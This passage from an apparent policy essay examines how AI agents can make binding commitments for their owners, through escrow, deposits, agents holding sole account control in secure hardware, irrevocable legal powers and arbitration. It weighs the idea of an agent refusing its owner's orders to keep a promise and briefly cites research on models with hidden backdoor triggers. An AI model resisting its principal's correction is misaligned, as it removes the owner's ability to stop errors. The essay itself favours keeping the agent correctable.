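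Some researchers leave the principal out and ask how advanced AIs would bargain with each other. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, Center on Long-Term Risk, June 2026) divides bargaining into two phases. In the first, each AI can commit to limits on how it will bargain, open or close channels through which it learns about the other's commitments, or prepare by thinking and developing new abilities. The second phase begins once each AI knows the single program the other has committed to. The programs then exchange demands and state what they will do if talks fail. If one AI insists on 50% of a resource and the other on 70%, each follows its fallback plan, which may be to start a conflict.

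The programs can be conditional. One program might demand everything if it can prove that the other would give in, and otherwise demand at least half. Unlike most of the economic models, this one doesn't assume that the two sides reach an equilibrium. It also lets an AI hand over its remaining decisions to a successor, so replacing an agent can be part of a commitment as well as a way to escape one.

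DiGiovanni's model assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that there is no private information, and it leaves out the strategic choices of the AIs' human developers. DiGiovanni expects that less credible commitments wouldn't change much about the most promising ways to prevent conflict between AIs. That may be true, but Ben can't use the model to decide whether to trust Ana's agent, because the model assumes the agent is credible and doesn't include Ana.

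Krier discusses a principal that is even harder to bind, the state. Those who hold political power can't credibly promise not to exploit it tomorrow, because no outside authority can enforce a contract against the state. "The sovereign can always renege," he writes. He suggests keeping public records of what agents have negotiated, which would make it politically damaging to take something with a clear price, and automating audits, which would make abuses of power easier to catch. Both measures would discourage a government from breaking a promise, but one willing to accept the consequences could still do it.

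Suppose a city's agent promises a developer ten years without a new tax. Even if the developer verified everything about that agent, the city council could end the deal with one vote. Ana controls her agent but not the courts, her bank or an escrow company, so it is easier for her than for the city to make a promise that others can enforce.

### Keeping a promise and accepting correction

Ben might prefer an agent that refuses to break the agreement even if Ana orders it to. But AI safety researchers generally want systems to be corrigible, which means letting the people responsible for them correct them or shut them down. An agent that keeps the agreement against Ana's orders is less corrigible.

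Ana has good reasons to want such an agent. Without it, Ben may not sign, and she would lose a deal she preferred to no deal. Schelling compares this with a company's right to be sued. The right looks like a burden once someone sues, but without it nobody would have lent the company money or signed a contract with it. Being unable to change one's mind can also protect a person from pressure. Schelling mentions a Yale rule that stopped instructors from changing a course grade once they had recorded it, so pressuring them was pointless. An agent that can't cancel the gift would likewise protect Ana from a persuasive campaign fundraiser in October.

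But Ana may have good reasons to cancel. She may have lost her job, or the charity may be a fraud. Her agent may have signed for 10% when she had authorised only 5%, or a bug may make it pay $6,500 every month. An agent that refuses all new instructions would keep paying in each of these cases. If the agent instead accepted new instructions when she gave a good reason, Ana could invent one.

It is also unclear whether developers can confine the refusal to one promise. When Zhou trained models to misbehave on a hidden trigger, the models' everyday answers changed too. Training an agent to resist its owner's instructions about one gift might have similar side effects, although Zhou's experiment didn't test this.

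Krier thinks an agent's alignment should follow its principal as the principal changes. He treats how deferential and corrigible an agent should be as an open question, probably without a single right answer, and expects markets to be fairly good at settling such matters. The market outcome is hard to predict here, because a customer like Ana gains from an agent that can bind her when she signs an agreement, but wants one that obeys her when she regrets it.

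The conflict becomes smaller if the agent obeys Ana openly. She would stay in control, because she could stop the agent or change its instructions at any time, but it would tell Ben whenever an order conflicted with the agreement. In the game, this turns a secret swap into one that Ben notices. If the notice reaches him while he can still withdraw, Ana gets 1 instead of 5 from breaking the agreement, which is less than she gets from keeping it.

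Once Ben has done his part, a notice is of little use to him. The agents could agree that, from then on, an order to cancel takes effect only if Ben's agent or an arbitrator also signs it. DiGiovanni lists a related idea among the abilities that AIs might develop, software that keeps the basic commitment separate from the conditions for renegotiating it. If Ana lost her job and asked to be released, Ben could demand money for his signature, so an arbitrator would be safer.

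The company that supplies the agent also needs an exception so that it can fix security faults. But if it can change the program for that reason, it could also change it as a favour to Ana. Ben would have to trust the company or get a notice of every update.

How far an agent should be able to refuse orders depends mainly on what it can do. A program that controls only $6,500 and won't cancel one gift can't do much damage, but an agent that reads Ana's mail, manages all her accounts and has learned to refuse her orders could do a great deal. It would be safer to have a small payment program refuse to cancel the gift and leave the agent under her control.

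## Limiting what the principal can undo

A small payment program that blocks the cancellation of one gift is one way Ana can make her promise harder to undo. The table lists five ways, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| What Ana sets up | What it binds | What it costs her | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of any change to her agent | Nothing, but Ben learns of the change | Very little | Ben learns too late to withdraw |
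| A deposit | Her conduct, if the possible loss deters her | Interest, and the risk of losing it by mistake | Breaches are too hard to detect |
| Escrow of the gift itself | The $6,500 | Interest, and the use of the money in an emergency | The holder goes bankrupt or the software has a bug |
| Credentials that only the attested program holds | One account | Setup, and the risk of losing the account | The bank gives her access again |
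| Legal authority she can't revoke | The property that the document names | A lawyer's fee, and control of the property | A court reads it narrowly, or she moves the property |

The last three suit clause (a), because a gift comes out of a specific sum of money. They help little with clause (b), because Ana can donate to the campaign from another account.

### Notice and a delay before changes

A compulsory waiting period before any change would give Ben time to withdraw and still let the company that supplies Ana's agent repair it. Suppose the attested program holds the key to the account that will pay the charity. An upgrade could then work like this:

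1. The company publishes the new source code and adds its hash to a public log.
2. For 14 days, the old program keeps running. Reviewers compare the two versions, and Ben's agent, which watches the log, can object or withdraw his money.
3. The new program starts in its own trusted execution environment and sends the old one a remote attestation.
4. The old program checks that the new program's hash has been in the log for 14 days. It then sends the key over an encrypted connection and deletes its own copy.

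The company can write any new version it likes, but that version can't touch the account until Ben has had his two weeks.

The log can use the same tree of hashes as Liu and Green's settlement contract, so nobody can remove an entry without changing the final hash. A dishonest operator might still show one log to Ben and another to the old program. To prevent this, several independent organisations can sign the latest hash after comparing what they see, and the program can accept only a hash that most of them have signed. The program also needs to get the time from outside services, because whoever owns the machine could set its clock forward by two weeks.

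Two weeks is a long time to leave a flaw unfixed if attackers already know about it, so the company and Ana should be able to stop the program immediately, even though neither can change it quickly. But a stopped program doesn't pay the charity, so Ben needs some other protection against a principal who switches her agent off.

### How large a deposit has to be

A deposit gives Ana a reason to keep the agreement even after Ben has done his part. In the game from the previous section, she gets 5 from breaking the agreement while Ben keeps it, and 3 from keeping it. If breaking it costs her a deposit D with probability p, she expects 5 − pD. Keeping it is at least as good when

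5 − pD ≤ 3, so D ≥ 2/p.

p is the chance that Ana loses the deposit. If Ben has a 50% chance of finding a record of her campaign gift, and an arbitrator would accept the record 80% of the time, then p is 0.4 and the deposit has to be at least 5. At exactly 5 she is indifferent between keeping and breaking the agreement, so the agents should set the deposit slightly higher. The same deposit is more than enough if Ana expects Ben to cheat, because she then gains only 1 by breaking the agreement herself.

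If each point is worth $1,000 to her, the deposit should be $5,000. The $4,000 the agents chose would deter her only if p were at least one half.

Ben usually won't know p. He should base the deposit on the lowest plausible value, because Ana can choose the method that is hardest to detect. Suppose he thinks p is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. The average of 0.4 again gives a deposit of 5, which would be enough if Ana were just as unsure as he is. But she knows how she would hide the gift. If she knows that p is 0.2, she expects to lose only 1 from a deposit of 5 and gains 2 from cheating, so Ben would need a deposit of 10.

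If p is 2%, the deposit has to be 100 points, or $100,000, which nobody would lock up over a campaign donation. Raising p is better, and the easiest way is to make Ana prove she complied instead of relying on Ben to discover that she didn't. For clause (a), she loses the deposit unless she produces a valid proof. If the proof is hard to fake, p is close to 1 and a little over $2,000 is enough. Clause (b) depends on what Ben can find, so it needs a much larger deposit or has to remain a weaker promise.

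If Ana can spare only $1,000, no value of p is high enough, because even a certain loss of $1,000 is less than the $2,000 she gains. She could split the agreement into ten equal parts, as Schelling suggested for contributions to the Red Cross. Breaking one part would gain her $200, so a deposit of $500 would be enough at p = 0.4, if Ben's agent checks each part before the next begins. Monthly gifts to the relief charity are easy to check this way, but donor reports often arrive too late. She could also pay a guarantor to put up the deposit for her. The guarantor would have to judge how honest she is, and would want the right to recover the money from her, since otherwise she would have little reason to care about losing it.

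Deposits also punish honest people who miss the deadline. Let q be the chance that someone who kept the agreement loses the deposit anyway, for example because they fell ill or a server failed. Keeping the agreement is then worth 3 − qD, and the condition becomes

D ≥ 2/(p − q).

With p at 0.4 and q at 0.05, the deposit rises to about $5,700, and an honest person expects to lose about $290 of it. With q at 0.2, the deposit is $10,000 and the expected loss is $2,000. That leaves Ana with 1 point, the same as with no agreement. If honest people lose their deposits more than half as often as cheats do, the agreement isn't worth signing.

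A gradual penalty would reduce this problem. After two weeks' grace, Ana could lose $100 for each further day without a proof, so five further days would cost her $500. If she never gave the money, she could not produce a valid proof and would lose the whole $5,000 after 50 further days. Even if nothing goes wrong, locking up the $5,000 from January until November of the following year would cost her about $370 at 4% interest.

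### Putting the gift itself in escrow

Ana can accept the loss of a deposit and break her promise anyway. If the gift itself is already in escrow, the promise can be kept without further action from her. She pays in $6,500 at the start, and the holder sends it to the relief charity on 1 December without waiting for instructions. Deleting or reprogramming her agent doesn't stop the payment. In the travel contract, the Airlock held the agency's fee on similar terms.

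Neither side should have to pay in first and hope the other follows. The escrow can return Ana's money if Ben's hasn't arrived within ten days. Once both have paid, any departure from the default payment could require signatures from any two of Ana, Ben and an arbitrator. Ana and Ben could then cancel the agreement together, but neither could do so alone.

In January, Ana doesn't know what she will earn. If her income falls to $60,000, she owes only $3,000. The escrow could send $3,000 in December and keep the other $3,500 until her return is ready, as long as the agreement counts a later payment towards the same year. If she wanted some of the money back, she would have a reason to file promptly. If she earned more than $130,000, she would have to add to the escrow, and a deposit could secure the difference.

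Escrow moves some of Ben's trust from Ana to the holder. An escrow company can go bankrupt or steal the money, and a smart contract can have a bug that lets somebody else take it.

### An agent with sole control of an account

Another approach is to give the attested program an account and lock Ana out of it. Members of the AI company Nous Research and of Flashbots, a research group that works on Ethereum, tried this in 2024 with an agent called TEE_HEE, which posted on the social network X. They did this because the human operators of earlier agents on X also had the passwords, so followers couldn't tell whether the agent or the operator was posting.

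Nous Research's *setting your pet rock free* describes how the agent took over the account:

1. The developers gave the program, which was running in a trusted execution environment, the login for an e-mail account. The program checked that the account had no recovery options and changed the password to one it generated itself.
2. It logged in to X through a browser and changed that password too. It linked the X account to the e-mail account from the first step and removed any phone number, connected apps and open sessions.
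3. It obtained an access token that let it post through X's software interface.
4. The processor signed a statement containing the program's measurement and the name of the X account.

The program had to take over the e-mail account first, because anyone who controlled that account could have reset the X password. The signed statement came immediately after the program changed the X password, so outsiders could check which program had sole access. The agent's Ethereum wallet was easier to secure, since the program could generate the key itself and never release it.

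The developers kept two ways to intervene. After seven days, the program printed the passwords in its log so that a human administrator could recover the account. The developers could also switch off the machine at any time. The agent sent its questions to a language model through a service called OpenRouter, and the attestation didn't show whether OpenRouter handled them faithfully. X could presumably also have suspended the account or returned it to its former owner.

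A smaller test on 3 October 2024 limited a person instead of an agent. A member of an online art community was allowed to post once from a well-known account (Flashbots, 2024). The access token would have allowed any number of posts, but the program in the trusted execution environment allowed only one. Ana could use the same method to give a payment program full access to an account while limiting it to one payment.

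Many more agents with their own accounts and wallets followed, but few had this kind of protection. Hu, Liu and Rong (2025) trace their spread from Truth Terminal, a chatbot that appeared on X in June 2024, to ElizaOS, an open-source toolkit for building similar agents. They describe Truth Terminal as managing its account and wallet independently, but the Nous Research team had cited it as an example of an agent whose independence nobody could check, since a person still had to post its replies or manage its passwords.

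By the end of 2025, Grigor and colleagues had compared seven platforms for "autonomous" agents and found none that made its agents fully independent of whoever ran the machine. On four of them, the operator controlled the agent. Some developers had impersonated their own agents for profit, and others had allegedly altered an agent's outputs so that it advertised a cryptocurrency or approved their salaries. The 2024 experiment showed that a program can take sole control of an account for a week, but this has not become normal practice.

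It would also be harder with a bank account, because Ana could walk into a branch with her passport and ask for a new password. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that people who give their credentials to another person or an AI are generally responsible to their bank for what follows, unless they have told the bank that they revoked the access or the bank broke its own security procedures. The bank therefore has good reason to act when Ana says she has revoked her agent's access. American consumers can also stop recurring electronic payments by telling their bank at least three business days in advance, a right they can't waive.

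A cryptocurrency wallet suits the method better, because whoever holds the key controls the money and no bank can override it. This also makes mistakes harder to fix. If the machine fails and no other copy of the key exists, the $6,500 is gone, so Ana would need an encrypted backup that only another machine running the same program could open. The relief charity would also have to accept cryptocurrency. A timed release like the one in the experiment would return the account to Ana once the gift was made.

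### Authority that Ana can't revoke

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), a summary of American common law that courts often follow, defines agency as a relationship in which one person acts on another's behalf and "subject to the principal's control". A principal can normally end an agent's authority at any time, even after promising not to, though breaking that promise may mean paying damages. Writing "irrevocable" in Ana's instructions to her agent would therefore not be enough to stop her from ending its authority.

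The main exception is what section 3.12 of the Restatement calls a power given as security. It looks like an agent's authority, but it protects someone other than the person who granted it. In *irrevocable agencies*, the lawyer Garrett Ham gives the example of John, who borrows $10,000 from Stacy and authorises her to sell a piece of his property and repay herself from the proceeds. John can't revoke this authority, because Stacy has a stake in the property itself. An estate agent working on commission has no such protection, because her only interest is in being paid for her work.

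Courts watch these arrangements closely. One example is the proxy, which is authority to vote someone else's shares. Under Delaware law, a proxy is irrevocable only if the document states that it is, and only while the holder has a sufficient interest in the shares or the company, as Justice Valihura explained in *Daniel v. Hawkins* (2023). In that case, a founder leaving a business had granted three people an irrevocable proxy over all 100 of a company's shares in 1997. A partnership that later acquired most of the shares agreed to be bound by it. More than 20 years later, one of the partners wanted to buy the shares, and the Delaware Supreme Court held that the proxy would not bind a new owner. Delaware courts resolve ambiguous wording in the owner's favour.

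The trial court's opinion in the same dispute, published by the Delaware Courts, explains the caution. An owner who can't end the arrangement also gives up the power to supervise the person acting under it, whose interests may come to differ from the owner's. AI safety researchers give much the same reason for wanting agents that people can correct.

Ana probably couldn't grant this kind of power directly to software. According to Daniel Kleinberger's textbook on American agency law (Kleinberger 2011), a machine or computer program can't be an agent. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act also treats a program as a tool, and a tool can't be owed a debt or have a stake in Ana's bank account.

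However, a person or company could hold the power and use software to exercise it. Ana could authorise an escrow company to send $6,500 from a named account to the relief charity, as security for the duty she owes Ben under the agreement. The Restatement allows such a power to be used for a third person's benefit, so it could plausibly cover this. Ben and Ana would still need an enforceable agreement, because the power must secure a real duty. No court is known to have applied the exception to an arrangement run by an AI agent, and a bank might refuse to cooperate without a court order.

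The shares in the Delaware case also suggest how the arrangement could fail. If Ana moves the money to another account, a power over the first one won't cover it. It would be simpler for her to transfer the $6,500 to the escrow company at the start, so that nobody needs power over her account.

Desai (2026) argues that client-server systems, in which one computer sends requests and another accepts or refuses them, may discipline AI agents more strongly than agency law disciplines human ones. An escrow server that accepts only payments to the relief charity fits this description. It has no way to carry out Ana's change of mind, whether or not she had a right to it. The law becomes important again when the server makes an error.

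### When a proof is missing

If no proof reaches Ben on 1 November, Ana may have broken the agreement, or her hosting company may have had a power cut. The agreement has to state in advance who bears the risk of an accidental failure like the power cut.

Credit card disputes show why the burden of proof should fall on someone who can realistically meet it. When a cardholder disputes a charge, the merchant can end up bearing the loss unless it can produce evidence that the cardholder authorised the payment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025), a law firm's analysis, points out that merchants have no accepted way to prove this when an AI agent placed the order, and may respond by blocking agents. Ana can get a receipt from the charity, so she should have to prove that she made the gift. She would be right to refuse a deal that required her to prove that she made no gift to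 a campaign.

For Ana and Ben, the rules could be:

| What happens | Who has to show what | What happens to Ana's deposit |
|---|---|---|
| Valid proof of clause (a), no objection within 14 days | Nobody has to show anything more | The part that secures clause (a) returns to her |
| No proof and no explanation | Ana has to provide a proof | She loses $100 a day after the grace period |
| No proof, but Ana blames an outage | Ana has to show that the outage stopped her | It stays frozen, and the daily loss pauses |
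| Ben says the charity's receipt is false | Ben has to give evidence | It stays frozen until a decision |
| Ben finds a campaign gift under Ana's name | Ben has to produce the record, then Ana can show that it belongs to someone else | It stays frozen until a decision |

If Ana chose the hosting company, its ordinary failures should count against her, since she could have paid for a backup, but a failure at the tax authority should not.

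A dispute shouldn't freeze more money than necessary. If Ben claims that Ana gave to a campaign, the escrow should still send her $6,500 to the relief charity on time. Whoever starts a dispute could also pay a fee of, say, $150 and get it back if they win. Ben could then no longer object to every proof for free, so few cases should need a decision. If an arbitrator charges $300 and one agreement in 20 leads to a dispute, arbitration costs an average of $15 per agreement.

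### Who decides

A program can deal with most missing proofs, because it only has to check a date and a signature. Contested evidence requires judgement, which Ana and Ben could leave to the courts. But the American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?* summarises a paper on agents and commerce by Bridget McCormack and David Hoffman, who expect courts to decide such cases with existing doctrines, and the results to be costly, fragmented and unpredictable.

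McCormack was then the chief executive of the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a not-for-profit organisation that runs arbitrations. The AAA would gain from more arbitration, but its proposals address a real gap. Fisher and McCormack (2026), in *Identity, Trust, and the Legal Foundations of Agentic Commerce*, suggest four layers of evidence:

- the identity of a human at the start of every chain of authority;
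- the organisation, if any, for which that person acts;
- a permanent record of the terms and the governing law that neither side controls;
- the limits of the agent's authority.

None of the layers has to be perfect, since a cheat would need to defeat all four. The amount of checking should depend on the stakes. Fisher and McCormack contrast a two-dollar data purchase with a five-million-euro contract. Ana and Ben's agreement is much closer to the first, so a verified bank account might be enough to identify each of them.

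In June 2026, the American Arbitration Association and Fisher's company, Integra Ledger, launched an open standard for the third layer. The association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol* explains that an agent retrieves the terms before it commits, checks their hash, and has the hash recorded with the payment. Each side keeps a copy of the terms. The parties can also specify which law applies and how they will settle disputes. The standard provides evidence of what they agreed to, but it doesn't make the agreement enforceable. Ana never pays Ben, so their agents would have to attach the hash to the payments into escrow or to her gift.

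The American Arbitration Association also offers an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes in which the parties submit only documents, according to its *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). Both parties have to opt in, and they first check whether the system has understood their submissions. The system then produces a decision, which a human arbitrator reviews, changes if necessary and authorises. It had issued no awards by March 2026, according to Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), so there was no record of how well it worked in real cases. The National Law Review reports that no court has yet ruled on whether such an award is enforceable.

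Ana and Ben couldn't use this service for a donation agreement today. A similar one might suit them, because their evidence would be a few documents, but the human review would limit how cheap it could become. Enforceability would matter less to them than to a builder trying to collect an unpaid bill, because the deposit is already in escrow and the holder has agreed to follow the arbitrator's decision.

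Someone would also have to connect the decision to the money. *ADRP* (Stone, 2026) proposes a protocol for this, in which agents submit bundles of proof to a dispute process that can send instructions to an escrow service. Like the format for signed receipts, it is an individual's internet draft that the Internet Engineering Task Force has not endorsed.

### Stopping the agent without stopping the payment

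Fisher and McCormack want an agent's authority to be revocable, while Ben wants the promise to be irrevocable. Ana can satisfy both by committing the money irrevocably to escrow and keeping control of her agent. She can shut down the agent in March, retrain it or replace it with another company's product, and the escrow will still send $6,500 to the relief charity on 1 December because the payment doesn't depend on the agent. If a bug makes the agent try to pay the charity every month, the escrow can lose no more than the $6,500 it holds.

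The agreement still needs exceptions for emergencies, designed so that Ana can't abuse them. Suppose a newspaper exposes the relief charity as a fraud. If Ana got her money back, she would have a reason to believe every rumour about the charity, so the arbitrator should send the money to a substitute that both sides named when they signed. Ana could then keep the $6,500 from being wasted, but a false alarm wouldn't get it back for her.

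Ana's agent might also have signed for 10% when she had authorised only 5%. A cooling-off period would deal with this by letting either principal cancel in person within seven days of signing, before any escrow money moves or Ben changes his plans. After that, Ana would need Ben's signature or the arbitrator's to cancel. If she lost her job, the 5% would shrink with her income, and the arbitrator could release more of the money if she needed it for rent. Ben would be accepting a slightly weaker promise, but a sensible person would be more likely to sign it.

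Faults in the escrow software are the hardest case, because Ben's protection depends on code that might be wrong. Ana, Ben and the arbitrator could each be allowed to pause payments for up to 14 days, but not to redirect them. Each could do this only once, since otherwise Ana could keep renewing the pause and never pay. During the pause, any two of them could approve a repair or move the money to a different holder. If they did neither, the payment would go ahead when the pause ended.
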